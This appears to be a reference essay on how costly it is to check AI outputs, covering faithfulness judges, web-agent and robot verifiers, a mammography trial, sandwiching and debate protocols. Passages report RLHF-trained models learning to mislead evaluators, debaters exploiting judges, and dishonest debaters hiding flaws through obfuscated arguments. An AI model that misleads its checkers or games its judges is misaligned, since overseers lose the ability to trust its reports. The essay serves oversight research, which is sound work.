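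Nobody knows how often a 43-cent verdict is wrong, so it can't yet serve as a check. Measuring its error rate requires people who have read the books. If they read 30 books at 400 minutes each and judge 40 claims per book at 5.4 minutes each, the work takes 308 hours. It is done only once, so spread over 10,000 later summaries it adds less than two minutes to each.

The estimate would still be rough. If 5% of the 1,200 claims are unfaithful, the test includes only 60 unfaithful ones. A model that misses 10 of them could have a true false-acceptance rate between about 9% and 28%. The rate may also change when a newer model writes the summaries, so people would have to repeat some of the work.

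Human labels can be wrong too. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four benchmarks in which each summary has a single human label. One unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful, but they had five models judge every sentence and found signs that people label a summary faithful when most of its sentences are. The evidence was consistent across all five models on two benchmarks and mixed on the others. An annotator then reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries labelled faithful, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. Most of these summaries had only a few sentences. A model can therefore agree closely with human labels and still pass unfaithful sentences, which is a good reason to measure its errors claim by claim.

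Famous books make a poor test because a model may summarize them from memory. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) found that for some works, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, summaries written from memory often beat those written from the full text, although the full text gave better results overall. A model that does well on *Hamlet* may do much worse on an unpublished contract.

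### How well models judge faithfulness

*LongNovel* (2026) tested models on 600 summaries of Chinese and English fiction, half of which contained errors. A model's score is the average of the share of faulty summaries it catches and the share of sound ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%. On texts of about 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v4-flash scored 83%, GPT-5.2-chat 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 67%. Only 100 summaries were of texts this long, so DeepSeek's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 90%. Stronger models have come out since. Many of the errors were deliberately inserted using models, and these may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

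Longer texts affected models differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 76% on the shortest texts to 67% on the longest, while DeepSeek-v4-flash rose from 79% to 83%.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 book summaries are faulty, and each summary covers a different 100,000-word book. A judge that catches 83% of faulty summaries and passes 83% of sound ones flags 83 faulty summaries and 153 sound ones. Reading the books for those 236 summaries takes about 1,570 hours, compared with 6,670 hours for all 1,000. The judge saves three-quarters of the reading but misses 17 faulty summaries.

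The most accurate judge may cost too much to run. For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers labelled 648 items by hand to tune and test several judges of faithfulness. Claude Opus 5's verdicts matched their labels best, but running it on the full dataset was too expensive, so they used Kimi K3 as their main judge.

### Finding what isn't there

Models are much worse at noticing omissions than at noticing added or altered facts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes of medical consultations, which are much shorter than books. They checked the notes against the transcripts and corrected them, then made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. A model judge scored both versions. Across eight ways of setting up the judge, the flawed copy scored lower than the corrected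 note 79–94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when one had been removed, where 50% is chance.

The researchers suggest that the question "Is anything missing?" gives a model no text to examine. Rewording the question or asking it several times helped little. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note worked better. One version, which also had more room to reason than the eight original setups, caught only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

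A list of facts is manageable for a medical consultation, where Fox and colleagues identified about 25 to 33 core facts on average. A novel contains thousands, and a good summary omits nearly all of them. Someone would have to rank them by importance, which requires knowing the whole book. Even for the medical notes, two models that graded the importance of the same details without written criteria agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. Agreement was much better with written criteria.

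People miss omissions too. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and did about as well on omissions as on false statements. The task was different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that a qualified reader with the source at hand can still miss many errors.

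### Contracts, patient records and technical reports

Any careful reader can judge whether a summary of a novel leaves out the ending. Professional documents often require training as well as time.

Suppose a supply contract limits the supplier's liability to £1 million. A summary reports the limit and cites the clause, and anyone can see that they match. But a definition 40 pages later excludes data breaches from the limit. Someone who reads the whole contract will see it, but may not connect it with the limit. A lawyer would know to look for such exclusions, and might also notice that the contract lacks a protection that similar contracts usually include.

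Checking patient records takes both lay readers and clinicians. Fox and colleagues report that two of three commercial AI note-takers wrote that physical examinations had taken place over the telephone. Anyone who knows it was a phone call can spot that error, but it takes a clinician to decide whether a missing test result could change a patient's treatment.

*OmitEHR* (2026) is meant to reduce how much clinicians have to read. It ranks sentences from a patient's hospital notes by importance, removes those that the summary already covers, and presents the rest as possible omissions. Two board-certified clinicians evaluated it by reviewing its top ten candidates for each of 25 hospital stays, along with ten from a rival method. Ten sentences take far less time to read than a full record, but a clinician who reads only those will miss any omission ranked lower.

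Summaries of technical reports are often hard to check because one part of a report qualifies another. Ma points out that authors may acknowledge a limitation in one paragraph without repeating it beside the claims it affects. For example, a summary could accurately report that a battery lasts ten years but leave out that the test covered only one temperature. An engineer would know whether that omission matters. Even then, the check would show only that the summary matches the report, which could itself be wrong.

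### Claims about the open world

A book's length limits how long it takes to read, but checking a claim about the world has no such limit. The checker may have to find sources, decide which to trust and keep looking when none of them answers the question.

Huang and colleagues measured this cost for machines. They had seven models write false or misleading news articles on 60 topics, then had an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the articles by searching the web. The table gives average costs per article in US cents, and r is the cost of writing divided by the cost of checking.

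| Model that wrote the article | Writing | Checking: model | Checking: web searches | Checking: total | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 7.24 | 14.36 | 21.60 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 6.87 | 13.79 | 20.67 | 0.007 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 4.34 | 6.03 | 9.44 | 15.48 | 0.28 |
| All seven models | 1.45 | 6.40 | 11.46 | 17.86 | 0.08 |

Checking cost more than writing for every model, partly because the checking model, Sonnet 4.6, is more expensive to run than the cheapest writers. But even if the checking model were free, the web searches alone would cost more than the writing in every row.

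Doing the check doesn't guarantee an answer. The agent could search only public sources, so it couldn't settle claims that required an expert or private data. Some articles were also misleading rewrites of true ones, and with one prompting method 83% of the claims in the rewrites still had support. An article like this can mislead even when most of its claims pass the check. Someone who has the original can compare the two directly, but a reader who comes across the rewrite may not know that an original exists.

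## Which answers can a person judge quickly and a machine cannot?

A person can check a picture made on request in a second or two, whereas checking a summary takes hours because they have to read the source. Anyone who asks for a picture of five cars on a street can see whether they got it, but nobody can write a short rule that would let a program do the same. Similar checks arise when only the person who asked knows what they wanted, and when the result is a physical object, such as a folded shirt.

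### Does the picture match the request?

The rules of Sudoku refer directly to the digits in the grid, so a program can apply them as written. But a program receives a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 points as about 3.1 million numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point. A rule for "car" would have to work from those numbers and cover every type of car, from every angle and in any light. Programmers instead collect images that people have labelled and adjust a model until its output matches the labels. The trained model then runs in a moment, but it may be unreliable on images unlike the ones it learned from.

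GenEval, a widely used 2023 test of image generators, has 553 requests for simple scenes. An object detector draws a box around each object, a second model identifies colours, and arithmetic on the boxes decides whether one object is above or beside another. The arithmetic can mark a correct picture of a suitcase under a table as wrong because the two boxes overlap too much.

When GenEval came out, its verdicts matched people's on 83% of images. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested it again on eight generators, with three people judging each image. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, a generator from 2022, GenEval's score was 44.8% and people's was 42.5%. GenEval had not changed as generators improved, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025, its score was 75.4% while people's was 93.1%. That 17.7-point error is far larger than the two or three points of improvement typically claimed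 for a new generator.

Finding this out took 23,226 human judgements, or about 65 hours if each took ten seconds. Newer automated judges need the same kind of re-testing. Kamath and colleagues tested three general vision models from 2024 and 2025 by asking each whether an image showed what the request described. Each model's answers matched people's well for images from generators older than the model, and less well for images from newer ones. Asking about each object, colour and number separately reduced the decline.

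Since then, machines have largely become able to judge whether an image meets a simple request like GenEval's. *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to re-examine 227 images that GenEval's checker had rejected, and the model judged that 190 of them met the request. These are a model's verdicts, but they are consistent with what people found in the re-test.

### Does the web page look right?

Wei points out that a team of engineers may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly tell whether it works (though not whether it is secure). Programs can do part of this check. *WebRISE* (2026) uses rules to measure alignment and colour, and adds a vision model for aspects of appearance that are hard to write rules for. In *LongWebBench* (2026), automatic scores correlated with people's scores at 0.92 for page length but only 0.60 for visual style.

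Setting up such a judge can take a lot of human time. For *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), 33 people made 7,920 judgements about which of two reconstructions of a page was more faithful to the original. At 30 seconds each, these would have taken 66 hours. The researchers fitted a simple formula to the judgements, which covered 1,872 comparisons, and used it to score another 8,128. Running the formula takes almost no compute, so counting only that compute would leave out nearly all of the effort, which was human time.

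### Did the web agent finish the job?

A web agent is an AI system that operates websites for a user. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 runs by web agents, then compared the labels with the verdicts of fixed rules and model judges. When two experts labelled the same run, they agreed on whether it had succeeded 89.3% of the time.

The rules were too strict. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, and the rule accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so an agent that named the right park in a full sentence failed. 83.8% of the runs the rules accepted had succeeded, but the rules accepted only 55.9% of all successful runs. They also changed the ranking of agents. On one set of tasks, Qwen2.5-VL scored 29.5% and GPT-4o 25.6% under the rules, but the experts gave them 33.3% and 42.3%.

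The model judges were too lenient. For each judge, at most 70% of the runs it accepted were real successes. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the cereal and stopped without buying it, but a judge reported a purchase. A person looking for an order confirmation would have seen that there wasn't one.

A year later, model judges were much better. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that writes its criteria before it receives the run, then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It agreed with human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. Its false-acceptance rate was 1% on one set of 140 runs and 8% on another set of 106. Building it took an expert three weeks and 32 experiments, in addition to the labelling. An AI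 research agent given the same design principles reached about 70% of the expert's quality in roughly a day.

Even an 8% false-acceptance rate can be a problem when most runs fail. The published rates imply that about 17 of the 106 runs succeeded. The judge would have accepted roughly 12 of those along with 7 failed runs, so more than a third of the runs it accepted would have been failures. It also rejected nearly a third of the successful runs in both sets. The human labels have errors too, since annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts after reading the judge's reasoning, mostly because they had missed a failure.

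Some of these tasks can be checked without interpreting a screenshot. For example, a program can read an application's stored data to find out whether an agent changed the right setting. In *OpenComputer* (2026), hand-written checkers like this matched people's verdicts on 113 of 120 computer tasks, compared with 95 for a model judge that used the same checklist. However, someone has to write a checker for each kind of task.

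### Is it what the person wanted?

A picture can show five cars on a street and still not be what the person who asked for it had in mind. That person can tell in seconds, without training. Nobody else can, however expert they are, and a program has no rule to apply, because only that person knows what they wanted.

A learned judge instead has to decide whether people like the owner would usually be satisfied. Rosset and colleagues ask whether "a reasonable user" would consider the task done. They assume, for example, that someone who asked for a table booked through Resy would accept a booking through OpenTable. Most people might, but someone with credit to spend on Resy would not.

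People's preferences also differ in ways that an average hides. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) compared models for several kinds of user, from beginners to AI researchers, and found that the preferred model depended on the kind of user. Tailoring answers to known facts about a user may not help much. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators compared tailored answers with generic ones, and the tailoring brought only marginal benefits, even with recent models.

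Model judges are getting closer to the majority view of human annotators. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 at first had a false-acceptance rate of 43%. After the researchers told it to be more conservative, its agreement with the majority rose from 0.40 to 0.48, and GPT-5.5 later reached 0.59. Human experts averaged 0.72 with one another. Even a judge that always matched the majority would be wrong about anyone who disagreed with the majority.

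Training a separate judge for each person would address this, but the setup effort would grow with the number of users. Suppose training a judge takes 200 comparisons from its user, at 15 seconds each. Every user would then spend 50 minutes on setup. If a user wants only ten pictures judged, looking at them is much quicker.

### Is the shirt folded?

A program that reads a robot's camera image of a folded shirt has no list of the cloth's edges and layers to compare with a definition of "folded". Someone in the room can see the shirt from any side and pick it up, while a judge that works from a video has only what the camera recorded.

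Models have particular trouble judging from video whether a robot has succeeded when success depends on contact. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms. The best model scored 77%, where guessing would score 50%. Models did well when an object's movement showed the outcome, but none scored above 60% on a set of assembly tasks that required precise contact. Whether a peg is fully in its hole may affect only a few dozen pixels, but a person in the room can check by tugging on it. Cropping the video to the relevant area raised the best model's score by only 2.3 points.

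The errors go in both directions, so no single correction would remove them. Navasardyan and colleagues found a bias towards reporting success when the evidence was unclear. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 matched human labels on 78 of 100 robot clips but tended to err in the other direction. It missed about a third of the successes but only a tenth of the failures.

Machines are close to being able to judge from video whether a familiar robot arm has succeeded. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge that scored 95.2% on new recordings of a robot that also appeared in its training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% on the same attempts, using only four frames from each. But Chen's judge scored 78.2% on robots and laboratories it had not encountered, slightly less than the model it was built from. People cannot always tell from video either. The person who labelled 200 clips from public collections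 could not tell in 65 of them whether the robot had succeeded.

The judge costs about 19 cents per 1,000 verdicts at the GPU price Chen assumes, not counting video processing. It learned from 52,598 recorded attempts. A person who took 20 seconds to label each would need 292 hours, which would cost about $5,800 at $20 an hour, while the finished judge could assess the same number for $10. Chen used other AI models to label 10,216 of the attempts. A laboratory with a different robot would still need people to label some of its own recordings, if only to find out how often the judge is wrong on that robot.

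### When the evidence doesn't exist yet

Judging a robot's attempt at a task often takes less time than making the attempt. Navasardyan and colleagues note that researchers usually compare robot-control programs on 20 to 30 real trials, too few to tell them apart with confidence. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 350 trials of each program. At three minutes a trial, including putting everything back in place, those 700 trials take 35 hours of robot time, even if a person judges each one instantly.

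Compute, human time and expertise therefore leave out a fourth quantity, made up of the waiting time before the evidence appears and the resources used to produce it, including equipment, materials and volunteers' participation.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows how long the wait can be. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one supported by AI. The software marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and estimated the risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read the image. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

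The saving wouldn't be worthwhile if the new procedure missed more cancers. Radiologists can't count missed cancers when they read the mammograms, because those cancers are in the ones they pass as clear. They are found later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

An earlier analysis covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion* recounts that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. This gave some evidence about how many cancers each procedure found, but not about how many it missed.

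How quickly someone can learn from the same mammograms therefore depends on the claim being checked. The times in the first two rows are approximate.

| Claim | What settles it | When the answer is available |
|---|---|---|
| The software rates this mammogram as high-risk | Running the software | Within seconds |
| This mammogram looks suspicious | A radiologist's reading | Within minutes |
| AI support finds more cancers at screening | Comparing the cancers found in two large groups | After tens of thousands of screenings and follow-up examinations |
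| AI support doesn't lead to more missed cancers | Counting interval cancers in both groups | About two years after the last screening |

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) could finally report the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The AI group's rate was 12% lower, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. It does meet the researchers' standard for being no worse, which allowed an increase of up to 20%.

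Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Those percentages also could not be calculated until the follow-up, because the total includes interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

Faster computers or more radiologists could not have shortened the follow-up. Enrolling twice as many women would have produced interval cancers at about twice the rate and narrowed the uncertainty, but a cancer that takes two years to appear would not have appeared any sooner. The results came out in January 2026, almost five years after the first women enrolled. A hospital that now buys a newer version of the software has to decide whether the results still apply to that version, and repeating the trial would take at least another two years.

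## Can more time or more computing make up for missing expertise?

Some checks, like the mammography trial, have to wait for evidence. More often the evidence exists, but the people available lack the training to judge it. They can take longer over each answer or get help from a computer.

### Half an hour and the whole web

Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested how far extra time helps in *GPQA*, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists who had or were studying for a doctorate in the question's field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they later recognised. People with similar training in a different field answered only 34% correctly, although they spent an average of over half an hour per question and could search the web. Random guessing would have scored 25%.

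GPT-4 scored 39% at the time. By late 2025 leading models had passed 90% on a subset of the questions, chosen because experts agreed on the answers and most non-experts got them wrong. A layperson who asks a current model will therefore usually get the right answer, but probably can't tell when the answer is wrong.

Enough time eventually makes up for missing training, because people become specialists through years of study. Four years at 2,000 hours a year is 8,000 hours, and *GPQA* shows only that half an hour is far too little. The 8,000 hours are also a setup effort, shared among all the answers the person later checks. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out in *Managing Verification Debt* that a claim an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days, and that a researcher from another field may be unable to assess it at all.

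Barnes and Christiano suggest in *Debate update* that an expert can be justifiably confident in an answer without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert relies on concepts that make the reasoning short, and may trust them because of long experience. A layperson with more time could read more steps, but nobody has written them down.

### Answers that learn to pass

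Checking also gets harder if the system that produces the answers has learned what its checkers approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with checkers who had little time. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and 10 engineering and computer science students ten minutes to judge each short program. The students could write and run their own tests.

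For 250 questions of each kind, the evaluators judged answers from models before and after RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which rewards a model for outputs that people approve of. Asking people about every output during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic stand-ins for human approval. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers.

| Task | Stand-in for human approval | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
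|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | A model trained on people's judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages | A model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy. The evaluators hadn't become careless, as they used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540). Those programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator thought of. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

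Both models were small and are now very old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the cause probably still applies. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

More time might well have helped the evaluators with the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. Reading one at 250 words a minute takes 15 minutes, and the evaluators had three. The questions took no specialist knowledge, and the answer key came from people who had no time limit. Wen and colleagues did not test longer limits, so their results don't show how much of the increase extra time would remove.

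### One tutor checks for the whole class

An expert can also check material once for many people who lack the training to check it themselves. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) studied a first-year economics course at a UK university. For half of the course, a lecturer used AI to make podcasts, lists of questions and answers, and study guides. A tutor the students knew checked everything against the course documents and corrected it before release. Producing and checking each week's set took about 30 minutes, by the tutor's estimate. Over five weeks that is 2.5 hours, or 1.8 minutes for each of the 85 students. If every student had spent half an hour a week on checking, that would have taken more than 200 hours in total, and they would have been checking material they were still learning.

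The researchers compared exam marks in the two halves of the course with marks from the year before, when neither half had such materials. By this comparison, marks in the half with the materials were 2.34 higher out of 50, and the share of marks below 30 fell by 24.7 percentage points. Nearly half of that fall comes from an increase in low marks in the other half of the course. Students may have moved revision time from one half to the other. The average gain also depends on a few students. Removing the earlier year's five lowest-scoring students reduces it to 1.56, which is no longer statistically significant, though the fall in low marks remains.

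The study had no group that received the same materials unchecked, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the tutor's checking and how much from the extra materials. It also didn't measure how many errors the tutor missed.

### Testing help from a computer

Researchers test whether a computer can make up for missing expertise with a design called sandwiching. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes its three roles. A non-expert supervises a capable model, using whatever form of help is on trial, and an expert who took no part then judges the result. The measure of success is how close the non-expert comes to what expert supervision would achieve:

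share of the gap closed = (assisted score − unassisted score) / (expert score − unassisted score)

If help raised non-experts' accuracy on *GPQA* from 34% to 50%, it would close about half of the 31-point gap between them and the specialists, but they would still get half the questions wrong.

Leike (2023) pointed out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that sandwiching works only where trustworthy experts exist. He preferred to plant a known flaw in an answer and measure whether people find it more often with help. In an experiment on summaries, people found more flaws when they had model-written critiques.

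A critique is a certificate that something is wrong. If a critic names a line of code and an input that makes it fail, a programmer can run that input instead of searching the whole program. But a critic that finds nothing has not shown that the program is correct. A critic can also be better than the person it helps. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes that CriticGPT, a critic from 2024, outperformed individual people, but a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

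### When a person adds something

Jain and colleagues found a way for people to improve on an AI fact-checker. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, which careful human raters had labeled as accurate or inaccurate. The AI fact-checker, which could search the web, matched 87.7% of the labels. Individual online workers, recruited for general competence rather than fact-checking skill, matched 75.1%, and a majority vote among them matched 80.6%.

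The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and treated the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Also showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations raised it to 91.3%, which reduced wrong labels from about 236 with the AI alone to 167.

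It also saves human time. If six people rate each sentence and each rating takes four minutes, rating the 280 sentences takes 112 hours, while rating all 1,918 would take 767.

Giving people the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as its quotations did not help. They did better on the sentences it had judged correctly but worse on those it had got wrong, so the overall gain disappeared. With quotations alone, they scored 79.3% where the AI was right, compared with 71.3% unaided, and did no worse where it was wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also describes how hard it is to help people who can see the output of a system they know is usually right.

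The benefit didn't last. By a later round, the same pool of workers had more practice, which gave them some of the improvement the computer had provided before. Their unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and showing workers the AI's full output, with its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate than they were unaided.

### Two AIs argue and a person decides

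In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Researchers hope each debater will expose faults in the other's case that the judge would have missed.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on little-known facts about science and technology. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a debate takes two or three minutes to read. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

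Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%, when a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which could be false. These results make the evidence for debate over a single adviser look stronger than it is, because the debate group started out worse than guessing. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right after a debate and 39 of 80 after talking to an adviser, a difference that could be due to chance.

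Combining several judges' answers, with more weight for the confident judges, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Single judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they were only 28% of the total. In an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, a smaller gain from a higher starting point.

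Replacing the human judge with a weaker model would save more human time, but the results were mixed. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Debate seems to help most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues, reviewing other experiments, report that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Jain and colleagues tried a one-round debate on their low-confidence sentences and found no improvement. In 2026, researchers trained models through debate, and accuracy on mathematics rose, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

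### Counting human judgements separately

The theory of debate separates two of the measures this reference compares. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) counts machine steps separately from questions to people. One of its examples is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, with instructions such as "leave out any study with a clear flaw".

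1. Debater A carries out the instructions and writes down every step. Where a step calls for human judgement, A predicts what a person would say.
2. Debater B reads everything and either accepts it or names one step as wrong.
3. The judge looks only at that step. If it is mechanical, the judge redoes it. If it depends on human judgement, the judge asks a person.
4. If the step is right, A wins. Otherwise B wins.

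Suppose the full task takes T steps and each question to a person is l symbols long. By the theorem, the debaters' work grows no faster than T log T and the judge's no faster than l log T, while the number of human judgements stays below a fixed limit however large T is. Increasing T from a million to a billion raises the debaters' bound about 1,500-fold and the judge's by 50%. The logarithm appears because B has to tell the judge where to look, and identifying one position among a billion takes about 30 bits.

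In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show that the judge of such a debate has to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits when the calculation consists of s elementary logical operations. For a billion operations, that is about 33 bits, with 30 giving the position of the disputed operation and the other three giving its result and two inputs.

The 2023 paper has a second theorem for judgements that vary from person to person. Debater A now predicts the share of people who would call a study flawed, say three-quarters. If B objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with A's prediction. The number of questions grows with K² but not with T, where K measures how much small shifts in people's answers change the final result.

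A fixed number of questions can still be large. The published procedure asks 192d² log 100 questions about the disputed step, where d is 150K rounded up. With K = 1 and natural logarithms, that is about 20 million. The constants are there to make the proof work, and a version of the theorem that the researchers checked in Lean uses different ones. In practice, 400 people would be enough to estimate a share to within about four percentage points. The theorem guarantees only that the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and raising that to 99% by majority vote would take about 130 debates.

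The theorems rest on strong assumptions:

- The debaters can predict human judgements accurately.
- Debater A can write out the whole argument in a form that people could in principle check.
- The judge can question separate copies of a debater that cannot coordinate their answers.
- The human answers are a sound standard, even if individuals vary.

The model also includes the number of questions but not the training needed to answer them. If the disputed step is whether a clinical trial had a suitable control group, asking one question instead of ten thousand saves much time, but the person who answers still has to understand clinical trials.

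In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that the debaters may not be equally able and that both may lack a reason to be truthful. They replace the two debaters with a single AI that has to convince the judge. This works if the result would stay the same with a small share of the human answers wrong, because the judge can then check a sample. If 1% of the answers are wrong, checking 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. No such method works for every task, since some results depend on every answer.

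### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found a more basic problem when they tried debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew contained a mistake, but neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose, for example, that the dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes, is prime. The debater argues that the number has no factor between 1 and some number X, and none from X upwards. A quick test shows that RSA-2048 is not prime, so at least one part of the argument must be false. But the honest debater can't tell which part to attack without knowing something about where the factors are. If the honest debater guesses, the opponent splits the chosen range again, and the debate will almost certainly end on a small range that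 contains no factor.

The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because a correct argument may also be long and face an opponent who says it probably contains a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could learn to distrust the factoring example, but they found no similar warning sign in the physics debates.

The 2023 procedure avoids the problem by making A write out everything, so B can search all of it. The drawback, according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, is that a model may reach an answer by a short method of its own even though the version people could check is too long for it to produce.

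*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, still splits a claim into smaller ones. The second, the estimator, now only gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, instead of having to find the false one. The prover then challenges the probability of one claim as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches a question that a person can answer.

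Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and nobody knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will most likely pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1, and after another round like this the error is 0.01. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so it gains very little by hiding a flaw from both sides. If the prover can't show that the estimates are wrong, the estimator wins.

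But the method rejects some correct arguments. It requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole. A claim that most studies support a drug is stable if two-thirds of them do, because it still holds if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be worthless. An argument with ten steps that all have to be right is less stable, since a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion. The guarantee is therefore weakest for long chains of reasoning.

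Checking the theory behind oversight that needs little human effort still took specialists. The first version of this work had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and later joined as authors. The current version dates from July 2026.

### What is left after the machine has checked

Checking the proof by machine would have exposed a false theorem, but it would not show what a true theorem means in practice. Suppose an AI system finds a new attack on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. Lean accepts its proof that a quantum algorithm solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Such a running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential.

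People who run secure systems would then need to know whether the attack breaks ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards built on lattices.

Knowing that the algorithm is quasi-polynomial would not settle this, because for a problem of size 1,024 the term covers both an algorithm that takes 2⁵⁰ steps and one that takes 2²⁰⁰. At a billion steps a second, the first would finish in 13 days and the second would take far longer than the age of the universe. Someone would also have to know whether the lattices in the theorem are the ones used in the standards, and how much further the method might go. As with the Riemann proof, the kernel would confirm only that the theorem is true, and cryptographers would have to judge the rest.

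Most research claims can't be checked by a program the way a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof. If AI agents run an experiment, anyone can confirm that their code works, but deciding whether the experiment answers the question takes someone who knows the field.

Specialists' time can run out even when machines do some of the checking. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe how OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts at different stages of verification, then revised or withdrew some of them. If a specialist needed ten hours to judge what each manuscript contributes, judging them all would take more than 7,000 hours.

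### Which substitutes work, and how often they fail

The error rates below come from different tasks, so they don't rank the methods.

| Substitute for expertise | Source | Wrong without it | Wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour a question and the web | Rein and colleagues | 75% (guessing) | 66% (specialists: 35%) |
| AI fact-checker, with lay raters on the sentences it is least sure of | Jain and colleagues | 19.4% (lay majority) | 8.7% (AI alone: 12.3%) |
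| Debate, one lay judge, science and technology | Carro and colleagues | 58.7% | 42.4% |
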